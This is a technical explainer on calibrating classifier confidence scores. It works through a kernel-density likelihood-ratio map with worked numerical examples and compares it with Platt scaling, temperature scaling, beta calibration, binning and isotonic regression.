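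Suppose the calibration set has four correct outputs, with scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two incorrect ones, with scores −1 and 1. A new output has a score of 2, and $L$ is 1.8.

| Labelled output | Distance from 2 | Height of bump |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, score 1 | 1 | 0.219 |
| Correct, score 2 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Correct, score 3 | 1 | 0.219 |
| Correct, score 4 | 2 | 0.047 |
| Incorrect, score −1 | 3 | 0.008 |
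| Incorrect, score 1 | 1 | 0.219 |

The four correct outputs have a total weight of 0.935 and all six outputs together have 1.162, so the probability of being correct is 0.935/1.162, or about 0.80. Computing the densities first gives the same answer. At a score of 2, the density is 0.935/4 = 0.234 among correct outputs and 0.227/2 = 0.114 among incorrect ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.06. Multiplying this by the base odds of 4 to 2 gives odds of about 4.1 to 1, or a probability of about 0.80.

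If the raw score were a logit and the model were calibrated, a score of 2 would mean $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. The calibration set suggests that this is too high, and that lower scores are further off:

| Raw score | Calibrated with the formula | Read as a logit |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

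Six outputs are of course far too few for a real calibration map.

### Choosing the steepness

If $L$ is very large, each bump is a narrow spike and the calibrated score depends mainly on individual labelled outputs. With $L$ = 10, a raw score of 2 in the example gets a calibrated score of 0.9998 because one correct output has that score. If $L$ is very small, the bumps are so wide that every labelled output has nearly the same weight for any new score. With $L$ = 0.2, the calibrated score rises only from 0.64 to 0.69 as the raw score goes from −1 to 4. As $L$ approaches zero, the calibrated score approaches the base rate of 0.67 for every raw score.

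*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) states this trade-off in terms of bias and variance. Wide bumps add bias because they mix in outputs whose accuracy differs from the accuracy at $y$, while narrow ones add variance because they leave few outputs in the average. The best width shrinks as the calibration set grows. *Taking a Step Back with KCal* (2022) calibrates networks with kernel densities based on a learned measure of similarity, and shows that the resulting predictions become calibrated if the width shrinks at a suitable rate.

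Fitting $L$ to the same outputs that supply the bumps doesn't work, because each output then helps to predict its own label. The next table gives the average log probability that the map assigns to the true labels in the example; values closer to zero are better. The last column shows the result of leave-one-out cross-validation, which omits each output's own bump when predicting its label.

| Steepness $L$ | Own bump included | Own bump left out |
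|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | −0.64 | −0.88 |
| 1 | −0.39 | −0.72 |
| 1.8 | −0.30 | −0.86 |
| 3 | −0.26 | −1.30 |

If we include each output's own bump, the fit keeps improving as $L$ grows. Without it, $L = 1$ is the best of these values, and larger ones do badly because the incorrect output with score 1 has the same score as a correct output.

Jeon and colleagues chose $L$ on separate development data and found that 1.8 worked best. Leave-one-out is the usual substitute when data is scarce, but it has a mixed record. On the protein classifier, Salamon and colleagues found that it almost always chose bumps that were too narrow, so the curves were full of small rises and dips. Hall and Kang (2005), in *Bandwidth choice for nonparametric classification*, showed that it generally performs poorly when the goal is to minimise the number of wrong yes-or-no decisions. That number depends on the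 densities at the few scores where the decision switches, and leave-one-out does not consistently estimate the error at single points.

Hall and Kang also found that the best width for yes-or-no decisions can differ from the best width for estimating a density. With $n$ samples, the best width for estimating a density shrinks like $n^{-1/5}$. If the two densities, each multiplied by its base rate, cross only once and curve the same way at that point, the best width for deciding which is larger shrinks like $n^{-1/9}$. For 10,000 samples these factors are 0.16 and 0.36, so the best width for the decision may be much larger. A calibration map has to be accurate at every score, not only at the crossing, so the narrower width suits it better.

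A rule of thumb can give a starting value for $L$. *Fast Exact Univariate Kernel Density Estimation* (Hofmeyr, 2018) uses Silverman's rule, which sets the standard deviation of Gaussian bumps to about $1.06\,s\,n^{-1/5}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ scores. The bump in the formula of Jeon and colleagues has a standard deviation of $1.81/L$. For 1,000 incorrect outputs whose scores have a standard deviation of 2, the rule gives a bump standard deviation of 0.53, or an $L$ of 3.4. Halving the bump's standard deviation would require 32 times as many outputs. The rule assumes that the density is shaped roughly like a normal curve, which is often not true of confidence scores, so the value still needs to be checked on data not used to build the density.

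Błasiok and Nakkiran use a different rule that needs no tuning. They set the width equal to the calibration error measured with that width, and find the value by binary search. The rule suits their purpose of measuring how far a model is from calibration. They point out that this purpose differs from finding the curve that best predicts correctness, so the rule is a doubtful way to choose $L$ for a calibration map.

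### The steepness depends on the score scale

A value of $L$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. Multiplying all scores by 10 while keeping $L$ the same makes the bumps ten times narrower relative to the data. Jeon and colleagues report 1.8 as the best value but do not state the scale of their scores, so their result gives no basis for using 1.8 in another system.

If the scores lie between 0 and 1, a steepness of 1.8 is almost certainly too small. This is a deduction from the formula, not a finding of the paper. Two scores can differ by at most 1, and the bump's height falls by a factor of only 2.05 between its peak at distance 0 and distance 1. Each density is an average of bump heights within this range, so the likelihood ratio must lie between 1/2.05 and 2.05. With a base rate of 90%, the base odds are 9, so the calibrated odds must lie between 4.4 and 18.5. Every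 output therefore gets a calibrated score between about 0.81 and 0.95, even a word that the recogniser scored 0.01.

The formula would distort the scores of even a perfectly calibrated model. If the model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the formula with $L$ = 1.8 maps a score of 1 to 0.56 and a score of 0 to 0.44.

Such narrow ranges would also distort comparisons between models. If one recogniser gets 95% of its words right and another 85%, the first recogniser's calibrated scores can only fall between 0.90 and 0.97, and the second's between 0.73 and 0.92. Choosing the higher score would nearly always mean choosing the first recogniser's output, whatever the raw scores were.

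If the scores span a range $R$, the formula can change the odds by a factor of at most $\cosh^2(LR/2)$, where $\cosh x = (e^x+e^{-x})/2$. For scores between 0 and 1 and a base rate of 90%, $L$ must exceed 3.5 before the formula can give any output a probability below 0.5. For logits between −5 and 5 and $L$ = 1.8, the maximum factor is about 16 million, so the limit has no practical effect.

Published widths for scores between 0 and 1 are much narrower. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* lists two calibration measures that use Gaussian bumps with widths of 0.08 and 0.01, one chosen by cross-validation and the other by trying a grid of values. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) uses 0.05. These widths correspond to an $L$ between about 23 and 181.

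The scale of the Apple scores is uncertain. The formula in the paper accepts any real number, which would fit logits. But Jeon and colleagues computed normalised cross entropy from the uncalibrated scores, which requires values between 0 and 1. They may have converted the scores before calibrating them, or the map may have been very flat.

A simple safeguard is to set the width in proportion to the spread of the scores. *Bayesian additive regression trees for evaluating treatment benefit predictors using observational data* (2026), which checks predictions of how much patients gain from a treatment, uses a fixed fraction of the observed range of scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant then leaves the curve unchanged. However, the range depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so the standard deviation is often a safer measure of spread.

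### Thin tails

Labelled data usually include few incorrect outputs with high scores and few correct outputs with low ones. At those scores, the map depends on very few bumps and on how they fade with distance. Suppose the lowest score in a calibration set is −2, from a correct output, and 50 incorrect outputs score −1. If the bumps are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives a new output that scores −8 a 0.93 probability of being correct, even though nearly all the low-scoring outputs in the calibration set were incorrect. This happens because a Gaussian bump falls so fast far outside the data that the nearest output, which here is correct, outweighs all the others.

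The bumps of Jeon and colleagues are much safer in this respect. Far from the centre they fall by a constant factor per unit of distance, so the ratio between any two of them levels off. With $L$ = 1.8, the same new output gets a probability of 0.11. In the worked example, the map levels off at 0.03 on the left and 0.996 on the right. One stray output can still have too much influence, since 0.11 is well above the 2% of low-scoring outputs that were correct. A simple remedy is to set a lower and an upper limit, each with enough labelled outputs nearby, and replace any score beyond them with the nearer limit.

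Another remedy is to widen the neighbourhood where outputs are scarce. *DBCal* (2022) does this automatically by estimating the density of correct predictions and the density of all predictions from the distances to the nearest labelled samples. In a test on individual pixels, with 32 images for estimating the densities and 8 others for evaluation, the average gap between calibrated score and accuracy was just over two percentage points.

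Very small densities can also cause arithmetic errors. In *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios*, first released in 2025, Gaussian densities of classifier scores became so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and the logarithm of their ratio was no longer finite. *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) solves this by working with logarithms throughout. If $a_i$ is the logarithm of the $i$th bump and $m$ is the largest of them, the logarithm of the sum is

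$$\log \sum_i e^{a_i} = m + \log \sum_i e^{a_i - m}$$

The largest term inside the second sum is 1, so the sum cannot round to zero. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, a Gaussian bump rounds to zero about 39 standard deviations from its centre. If the standard deviation is 0.01, that distance is only 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bump used by Jeon and colleagues rounds to zero only at about 410 standard deviations, so it rarely needs this treatment.

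Some kernels are exactly zero beyond a fixed distance, so both densities can be zero at a new score. For yes-or-no decisions, Hall and Kang then move from the new score towards the data until one density is no longer zero, and choose the class with that density. Hofmeyr notes that such kernels also make leave-one-out likelihood unreliable for choosing the kernel width, because an isolated output has zero likelihood under the density estimated from the others.

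### Scores piled at 0 or 1

Accurate networks often give nearly all their outputs a score close to 1, which leaves few lower-scoring outputs for estimating the densities. Salamon and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with about 99.7% accuracy. Of the roughly 1,000 test images for the digit 0, only four correct ones scored below 0.99, and there were only eleven incorrect outputs. They judged these data far too sparse to show how accuracy depends on the score. In such cases, they suggest ignoring the score and reporting the overall accuracy for the predicted class.

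When there are more errors to learn from, converting the scores to logits can help, because scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 become 4.6 and 9.2, which the formula can treat differently. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) uses the logit scale when smoothing scores to measure calibration. The logits should come directly from the network if possible, because 32-bit arithmetic turns every logit above about 17 into a probability of exactly 1, which erases the differences between them.

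The logit scale also removes the edges at 0 and 1, which cause errors of their own. No labelled output scores above 1, so the weighted fraction at 1 can only average over scores at or below it. For the perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread scores, $L$ = 36 maps a score of 1 to 0.96. Błasiok and Nakkiran handle the edges by reflection, which folds the part of a bump that would extend beyond 1 back into the interval. This corrects the densities, but at a score of exactly 1 it doubles the height of every bump, so the ratio stays at 0.96. Salamon and colleagues regard edge effects as negligible at any reasonable width. That may be true for a plot, but an error of four percentage points matters to an application that accepts only outputs above 0.99.

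If many outputs have exactly the same score, the natural estimate of the probability is the share of them that are correct, with no smoothing needed. Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend this when predictions take only a few values, as in Finnish rain forecasts issued in multiples of 10%. It also applies to a language model that states its confidence in round figures.

### Maps that rise and fall

Nothing in the formula forces the calibrated score to rise with the raw score. Adding one incorrect output with a score of 3 to the worked example is enough to cause a dip:

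| Steepness $L$ | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| 1.8 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

With $L$ = 5 or 1.8, an output with a raw score of 3 ranks below one with a score of 2. The wider bumps at $L$ = 1 remove the dip but also pull the values at scores 2 and 4 towards the base rate, which is now 0.57.

Salamon and colleagues use this effect to choose the width. They start with narrow bumps, compute the map on a grid of scores, count how often its slope changes sign, and widen the bumps until the count is low enough. In Jeon and colleagues' formula, this means starting with a large $L$ and lowering it. Allowing no sign changes gives a map that always rises, but Salamon and colleagues prefer to allow two, because this fits most classes better and alters the curve only slightly. They also advise looking at every map before using it.

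Their own results raise a doubt about this advice. They report that allowing four sign changes, or choosing the width by leave-one-out, lowered errors on new data even further, which they attribute to fitting noise. Fitting noise in one set of outputs should not improve predictions for another, so at least some of the extra rises and dips may have been real. However, the digit networks had plentiful, evenly balanced data, and narrow bumps are riskier for classes with few examples.

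### Running cost

Computing kernel density estimates directly requires one kernel evaluation for every pair of a labelled output and a new score. With 100,000 labelled words and a million new ones, that is 100 billion evaluations. Storing all the pairs can also exhaust memory. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, so a table of all its pairs has 2.5 billion entries. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* avoids this by drawing 5,000 images at random ten times and averaging the ten resulting curves.

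A calibration map allows an easier solution because it depends on only one number. A program can compute the map once at 1,000 evenly spaced scores and interpolate between them. With 100,000 labelled words, this requires evaluating 100 million bumps, but each new score then needs only a lookup. The spacing between scores has to be small compared with the width of a bump.

Faster methods are useful when the map must be recomputed many times, for example while choosing $L$. One method groups the labelled scores into many fine bins and puts a single weighted bump on each. Another, which Błasiok and Nakkiran use, is the fast Fourier transform. In Hofmeyr's tests on samples of 1,000, the binned method with Gaussian bumps had almost exactly the same error as the direct calculation.

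Hofmeyr's own method is exact and needs no bins. It works for bumps made of an exponential, $e^{-|x|}$, times a polynomial in $|x|$. In the simplest case the bump is the exponential alone, with width $h$. After sorting the scores so that $y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots$, let $S_j$ be the total height, at score $y_j$, of the bumps on all outputs up to and including the $j$th. Moving to the next score shrinks every one of those bumps by the same factor, and the next output adds a bump of height 1:

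$$S_{j+1} = e^{-(y_{j+1}-y_j)/h}\,S_j + 1$$

One pass from left to right and another from right to left give all the sums, so once the outputs are sorted, the computing time grows in proportion to their number. The bump that Jeon and colleagues use does not have this form, but one of Hofmeyr's, $(1+|x|)e^{-|x|}/4$ with $x$ set to $L$ times the distance, is a close substitute. Using it changes the answer in the worked example from 0.804 to 0.807.

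### Compared with bins and forced monotonicity

The older alternative divides the scores into bins and reports the share of correct outputs in each. With a bin boundary at 0.80, raw scores of 0.799 and 0.801 can get quite different probabilities, while 0.801 and 0.899 may get the same one. The density formula has no bin boundaries and rarely gives different raw scores the same probability. It still requires choosing how much to smooth, since $L$ has the same role as the bin width.

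Bins are also noisy. Salamon and colleagues drew ten-bin charts for the same digit classifiers from two separate test sets of about 1,000 images per digit, and the charts differed visibly. In their comparison on proteins, bins still had some of the lowest errors, and kernel densities were generally as good or a little better. This is weak evidence for either method because they fitted and scored the maps on the same proteins. The clearer advantage of kernel densities is that they give a smooth curve that does not depend on the choice of bin boundaries.

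Other methods force the map from score to probability to rise with the score. This preserves the ranking of the outputs and suppresses many accidental dips, but such a map cannot represent a real dip. For instance, a recogniser might give its highest scores to a stock phrase that it produces whenever the audio contains only background noise. A rising map would spread those errors over neighbouring scores, while the density formula can lower the probability just at the scores where they occur.

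*Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) gives some evidence from simulations with known likelihood ratios. When the score measured only how similar two samples were, or only how typical they were, kernel densities came closer to the true ratios than a mapping constrained to increase with the score. Both kinds of score leave out part of the relevant information, so the result may not carry over to neural-network confidence scores.

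The main risk of the density formula is that smoothing blunts sharp changes in accuracy. If accuracy jumps from 60% to 95% within a range of scores narrower than a bump, the map shows a gentle slope, too high on one side and too low on the other. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) found errors of this kind when it estimated a density of classifier scores for each of two groups. The estimated likelihood ratio had the right overall shape, but its peak was too low and it had spurious features where data was scarce. For confidence scores, a peak that is too low means the most reliable outputs get too little confidence.

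## Choosing among other calibration maps

The density formula works for almost any pair of score densities, but it needs enough labelled outputs near every score. Most other calibration maps need fewer labelled outputs because they rely on stronger assumptions. Some assume a shape for each density, some assume a shape only for the ratio of the two, and isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of being correct never falls as the score rises. These assumptions help when they are roughly true, but a false one causes an error that more data will not remove.

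### Two Gaussians with the same variance

Suppose the scores $y$ of correct outputs follow a Gaussian (normal) curve with mean $m_c$, and those of incorrect outputs follow one with mean $m_w$ and the same variance $v$. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid c)}{p(y\mid w)} = \frac{(y-m_w)^2-(y-m_c)^2}{2v}$$

Because the variances are equal, the $y^2$ terms cancel and leave a straight line, $ay+b$, with

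$$a=\frac{m_c-m_w}{v},\qquad b=-a\,\frac{m_c+m_w}{2}$$

The slope is the difference of the means divided by the variance, and the line crosses zero midway between the means. Adding the logarithm of the base odds gives the logit of the probability of being correct, so the calibration map is a logistic curve:

$$P(c\mid y)=\sigma\!\left(ay+b+\log\frac{P(c)}{P(w)}\right)$$

van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, proposed this closed form for programs that decide whether two recordings come from the same speaker. Same-speaker pairs take the place of correct outputs, and different-speaker pairs that of incorrect ones. The method needs only two means and a variance, which is a weighted average of the variances of the two groups.

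The worked example for the density formula had correct outputs with scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 and incorrect ones with scores −1 and 1. The means are 2.5 and 0, and the variances are 1.25 and 1. Weighting the variances equally gives a $v$ of 1.125, a slope of 2.22 and an offset of −2.78. A score of 2 then has a log-likelihood ratio of 1.67. Adding 0.69, the log of the 4-to-2 base odds, gives a probability of 0.91, compared with 0.80 from the density formula. The bumps in that formula roughly double the variance of each density, which flattens the map. Six outputs are too few to show which probability is closer to the truth.

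### The consistency condition

If a score $x$ is already a calibrated log-likelihood ratio, computing the log-likelihood ratio of $x$ must give $x$ back:

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid w)}=x$$

For example, at $x=2$, the density of correct outputs should be $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times that of incorrect ones. A model that doubles every calibrated value fails this condition because, where its score is 4, the true ratio is still about 7.4 when it should be $e^4 \approx 55$.

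Under this condition, $p(x\mid c)=e^x\,p(x\mid w)$, so each density determines the other. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer show that if one is Gaussian, the other must be too, with means of $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared variance of $2\mu$. The equal error rate then determines $\mu$, and therefore both densities. At an equal error rate of 10%, for instance, the calibrated scores have means of ±3.28 and a standard deviation of 2.56. If two models have Gaussian calibrated scores and the same equal error rate, their score densities after calibration will be the same, however their raw scores were distributed.

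To test the closed form, van Leeuwen and Brümmer cut telephone recordings to 5, 10, 20 or 40 seconds, or left them whole. Each trial compared two recordings, so pairing the five lengths gave 25 lists of trials, with equal error rates from 2.9% to 26%. They fitted the maps on 427,375 trials from a 2008 evaluation and applied them to about 10 million from 2010. They measured a loss that is 0 for perfect likelihood ratios and 1 for a program that always reports a log-likelihood ratio of 0. The mean loss over the 25 lists was 0.375 with the closed form and 0.376 with logistic regression, which finds the slope and offset by repeated adjustment. The lowest mean achievable without reordering the scores was 0.370.

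These lists suited the method unusually well, since a measure of the relative spread of the two densities averaged 0.99, where 1 means equal variance. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer expect the closed form to fail when scores are not close to Gaussian, and do not recommend it as a general technique. Confidence scores near 1 are not Gaussian, but their logits may be closer to it, so it makes sense to plot the two densities on the logit scale before using the formula.

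### Platt scaling

Platt scaling uses the same curve, $\sigma(ay+b)$, but fits $a$ and $b$ directly to the labels by maximum likelihood. The base rate of the calibration set becomes part of $b$. John Platt introduced the method in 1999 for support vector machines, after others had fitted a Gaussian to the scores of each class. He objected that the real densities were often far from Gaussian and that this approach could give a non-monotonic map.

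Such a map is easy to construct. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct outputs, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. Because the variances differ, the $y^2$ terms don't cancel, and the log-likelihood ratio is $-0.375y^2+3y$ plus a constant, which peaks at $y=4$. An output that scores 6 gets a lower probability of being correct than one that scores 4. About 16% of correct outputs score above the peak.

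Platt chose a sigmoid because it fitted the outputs of support vector machines well, as *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (2025) notes. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes Platt scaling as derived from normal densities with equal variance. That derivation leads to the formula, but the method only needs the log-likelihood ratio to be linear in the score, which is also true of two exponential densities, for example.

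Platt scaling has only two parameters, so it can work with a small calibration set, but it has trouble when the scores perfectly separate correct from incorrect outputs. The likelihood then keeps rising as the slope grows, and the fitted curve turns into a step from 0 to 1. To prevent this, Platt replaced the labels 1 and 0 with the softer targets $(N_c+1)/(N_c+2)$ and $1/(N_w+2)$, where $N_c$ and $N_w$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect outputs. With four correct and two incorrect outputs, the targets are 0.83 and 0.25. *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, gives pseudocode for a fitting procedure that converges and avoids numerical difficulties.

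A more common mistake is to apply the formula to probabilities instead of logits. Setting $a=1$ and $b=0$ leaves a calibrated model unchanged when the inputs are logits, but no choice of $a$ and $b$ does so when they are probabilities. For example, a curve that maps 0.1 and 0.9 to themselves lowers 0.99 to 0.94, and its output never exceeds 0.94. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, applies the formula to probabilities when a model supplies only those. Berta and colleagues tested both versions on 13 sets of predictions from image networks. The logit version reduced the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the label, by an average of 0.034, compared with 0.011 for the probability version.

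### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's raw class scores $z_k$ by one number, $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two classes, $T=2$ halves the logit, so 0.99 becomes 0.91. The predicted class stays the same. Fitting $T$ is a simple search for the one number that minimises the cross-entropy loss on the calibration set. The method needs the whole output distribution, but not necessarily the raw scores. Berta and colleagues got practically identical results using the logarithms of the output probabilities instead.

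Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it needs the least data of these maps. *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* describes it as consistently strong when only the confidence in the top class matters. In one test in *Combining Priors with Experience* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), temperature scaling lowered the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.8 to 0.7 percentage points for an image network on CIFAR-10.

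Temperature scaling cannot correct a constant bias, because it has no offset. With two classes, a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for every $T$, even if 70% of the outputs with that score are correct. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling failed on models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. These models were ensembles of decision trees trained with extra weight on the rarer class, and this weighting gathered their scores into two clusters. Temperature scaling probably failed because class weights multiply the odds by a constant. This adds the same amount to every logit, and temperature scaling cannot remove that amount because it only divides the logits.

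Dividing by $T$ has another limitation that matters when comparing models. With more than two classes, it can change how a model's outputs rank by confidence, as Cacioli's experiment showed, and the new ranking can be worse. A strictly increasing map applied afterwards to the top probability alone would preserve the ranking.

### Beta calibration

Beta densities are a natural choice for scores between 0 and 1. A beta density is proportional to $s^{\alpha-1}(1-s)^{\beta-1}$, which can form a hump, lean to one side or pile up at either end, depending on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If correct and incorrect outputs each have a beta density, Bayes' rule gives

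$$P(c\mid s)=\sigma\big(a\log s-b\log(1-s)+k\big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are differences between the exponents of the two densities, and $k$ combines the constants and the base rate. The curve rises everywhere if $a$ and $b$ are both nonnegative and at least one is positive. Ordinary logistic regression on $\log s$ and $-\log(1-s)$ fits the three parameters.

Platt scaling on logits is the special case $a=b$. Letting $a$ and $b$ differ allows different corrections at the two ends of the scale. With $a=1$, $b=0.5$ and $k=0$, a score of 0.01 stays at 0.01, but 0.99 falls to 0.91. These settings would suit a recogniser whose low scores are accurate but whose high scores are too high. The method can also leave a calibrated model's scores unchanged, with $a=b=1$ and $k=0$.

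In *Beta calibration*, Kull, Filho and Flach (2017) found that the beta map worked better than the logistic curve for naive Bayes and AdaBoost, two older kinds of classifier whose scores are often distorted. The beta map can still fail when a score density has two separate humps, for example because a recogniser handles both clean and noisy recordings. Scores $s$ of exactly 0 or 1 need a small adjustment first, because $\log s$ or $\log(1-s)$ would be infinite.

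### Histogram binning

Histogram binning, the older alternative to the density formula, treats all scores within a bin alike but otherwise assumes nothing about the shape of the densities. Each of its $B$ parameters is the share of correct outputs in one of $B$ bins, calculated from that bin's outputs alone.

Binning needs a lot of data. By a standard bound that Dong and colleagues cite, a bin needs about 600 outputs to keep the chance of overestimating its accuracy by more than 0.05 to at most 5%, so ten bins would need 6,000. This is a worst case, and bins with an accuracy near 1 need fewer. Confidence scores also cluster near 1, which leaves most bins almost empty if they have equal width. Choosing boundaries that put the same number of outputs in each bin avoids this, but the lowest bin may then cover half the scale.

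Binning is also awkward for choosing between models, because all outputs in a bin get the same probability and a higher bin is not guaranteed to have a higher probability than the one below it.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression finds the map that comes closest to the labels, in squared error, among all maps that never fall. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, starts with the labels in order of score. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and then checks whether the new average is lower than its own predecessor. Here it is on six outputs, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect:

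| Score | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After pooling 0.70 and 0.81 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| After adding 0.62 to the pool | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The 0 at 0.81 is lower than the 1 at 0.70, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 0.5. That is lower than the 1 at 0.62, so it replaces all three with their average, 2/3. No value is now lower than the one before it, so the algorithm stops.

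The result resembles a histogram whose bin boundaries come from the data. It has no fixed number of parameters, because more data can produce more steps. *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition* (Brümmer, Swart and van Leeuwen, 2014) points out that, on the outputs used for fitting, this map is the best rising one for every proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule is a measure that rewards honest probabilities.

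The flexibility can do harm on new outputs. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) warns of overfitting when the calibration set is small, and of ties that disturb the ranking, which Platt scaling and beta calibration preserve. Both problems occur in the example, where scores of 0.62 and 0.81 have become equal and everything from 0.90 upwards has a probability of 1 because of just two correct outputs. If two models have maps like this, their most confident outputs will all tie at 1, and highest-confidence selection will be unable to choose between them.

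Centred isotonic regression removes most ties. It assigns each pooled value to the average score of its pool and draws straight lines between these points. A score of 0.71 then gets the pooled value 0.67, and a score of 0.63, halfway between 0.55 and 0.71, gets 0.33.

Venn–Abers calibration deals with the extreme values. It adds the new output to the calibration set twice, once labelled incorrect and once labelled correct, and fits an isotonic map each time. The two maps give the new output probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$ respectively, and the method combines them as $p_1/(1-p_0+p_1)$. Suppose the new output scores 0.99. When it is labelled incorrect, the fit pools it with the two outputs scoring 0.90 or higher, both correct, so $p_0$ is 2/3, while labelling it correct gives a $p_1$ of 1. The combined probability is 0.75, which is more sensible than 1 when the calibration set has only six outputs.

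### Straight lines and curves

Platt scaling is a straight line on the logit scale. Brümmer and colleagues measured how much a curve improves on it, using scores from one speaker recogniser. They fitted the maps to about 42 million scores, only 0.07% of which came from same-speaker pairs, and tested them on about 9 million others.

The straight lines were accurate only over a limited range of thresholds. Giving same-speaker pairs more or less weight during fitting moved that range, but made the map worse elsewhere. The curves needed no such weighting:

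| Assumed score densities | Parameters | Accuracy on new scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussians, shared variance (straight line) | 3 | Good only near the chosen thresholds |
| Gaussians, separate variances | 4 | Good over a wider range |
| Student's t (heavier tails) | 6 | Worse than separate Gaussians at the highest thresholds |
| Normal-inverse Gaussian (tails and skew) | 8 | Best of the density models |
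| None (isotonic regression) | Not fixed | Very good except at the highest thresholds |

Brümmer and colleagues attribute the isotonic map's weakness to overfitting, because few different-speaker pairs scored that high in the data used for fitting. Even a set of 42 million scores can contain too few in the region that matters. They suspect that the t densities did badly because these densities are symmetric and could imitate skew only by making both tails heavier. They hesitated to recommend the most flexible densities without further tests, because the data came from a single recogniser and the score distributions had shifted slightly between fitting and testing.

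If an application uses one fixed threshold, a straight line fitted to be accurate at that threshold can be enough. Choosing between models requires a map that is accurate across the whole scale, because the two scores being compared can fall anywhere on it.

### Errors that bins hide

A smooth map can look better calibrated than it is. The usual check sorts the calibrated scores into bins and compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct outputs. Suppose half of the outputs in a bin score 0.85 and are correct 95% of the time, while the other half score 0.95 and are correct 85% of the time. The average score and the share of correct outputs are both 0.90, so the measured error is zero, although every score is wrong by 0.10.

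Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning a model's scores never increases its true calibration error and can hide nearly all of it. They also showed this effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, by applying Platt scaling to a network with 64.3% accuracy. They used 20,000 images to fit the scaling and 25,000 to measure the error. With 15 bins, a common choice, the error appeared to be about 0.02, but with more bins it was at least twice that.

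Histogram binning does not have this problem, because its map produces only $B$ different values, and anyone can check each value against the outputs that received it. Kumar and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. Their scaling-binning method fits a smooth curve, divides the scores into bins with equal numbers of outputs, and gives each bin the curve's average value there. Within a bin, the curve's values vary much less than the labels, which are all 0 or 1, so the averages need less data. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, the method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2+B$ outputs, compared with $B/\epsilon^2$ for histogram binning. For $\epsilon=0.05$ and 100 bins, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 500 outputs instead of 40,000. With 1,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10 and 100 bins per class, the calibration error was 35% lower than with histogram binning.

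The drawback of binned maps is that they give all outputs in a bin the same value, which worsens results in tests of overall quality. On 832 sets of predictions from tabular data (rows of measurements, as in a spreadsheet), Berta and colleagues ranked scaling-binning third of twenty by binned calibration error, but nineteenth by average improvement in the Brier score, where it did worse than no calibration. Histogram binning with equally filled bins came first by binned calibration error and last by improvement in the Brier score. Choosing a map by binned error therefore tends to favor binned maps.

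### Recent comparisons

The benchmark by Berta and colleagues is the largest, with nearly 2,000 dataset-model combinations. They mainly compared maps by how often each achieved a better Brier score than the others. On two-class problems, the best three on average were Platt scaling on logits, beta calibration and quadratic scaling, which adds a squared logit term of the kind that arises when the two classes' logits are Gaussian with different variances. All three are smooth curves with two or three parameters.

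How much the choice matters depends on the model. On the 832 tabular combinations, the best map lowered the Brier score by 0.0036 on average, with a margin of error about as large. On the 13 image combinations, Platt scaling lowered it by 0.034, and several other maps came close. Temperature scaling, which lacks Platt scaling's offset, lowered it by 0.028.

A kernel-smoothed map similar to the density formula did poorly on the image networks, with a gain of only 0.006. Berta and colleagues set the kernel width by a rule of thumb, which with 1,000 calibration outputs gives the kernels a standard deviation of about 0.12 in the middle of the scale. That is wide for scores between 0 and 1, so the result is more evidence against using untuned widths than against the density formula.

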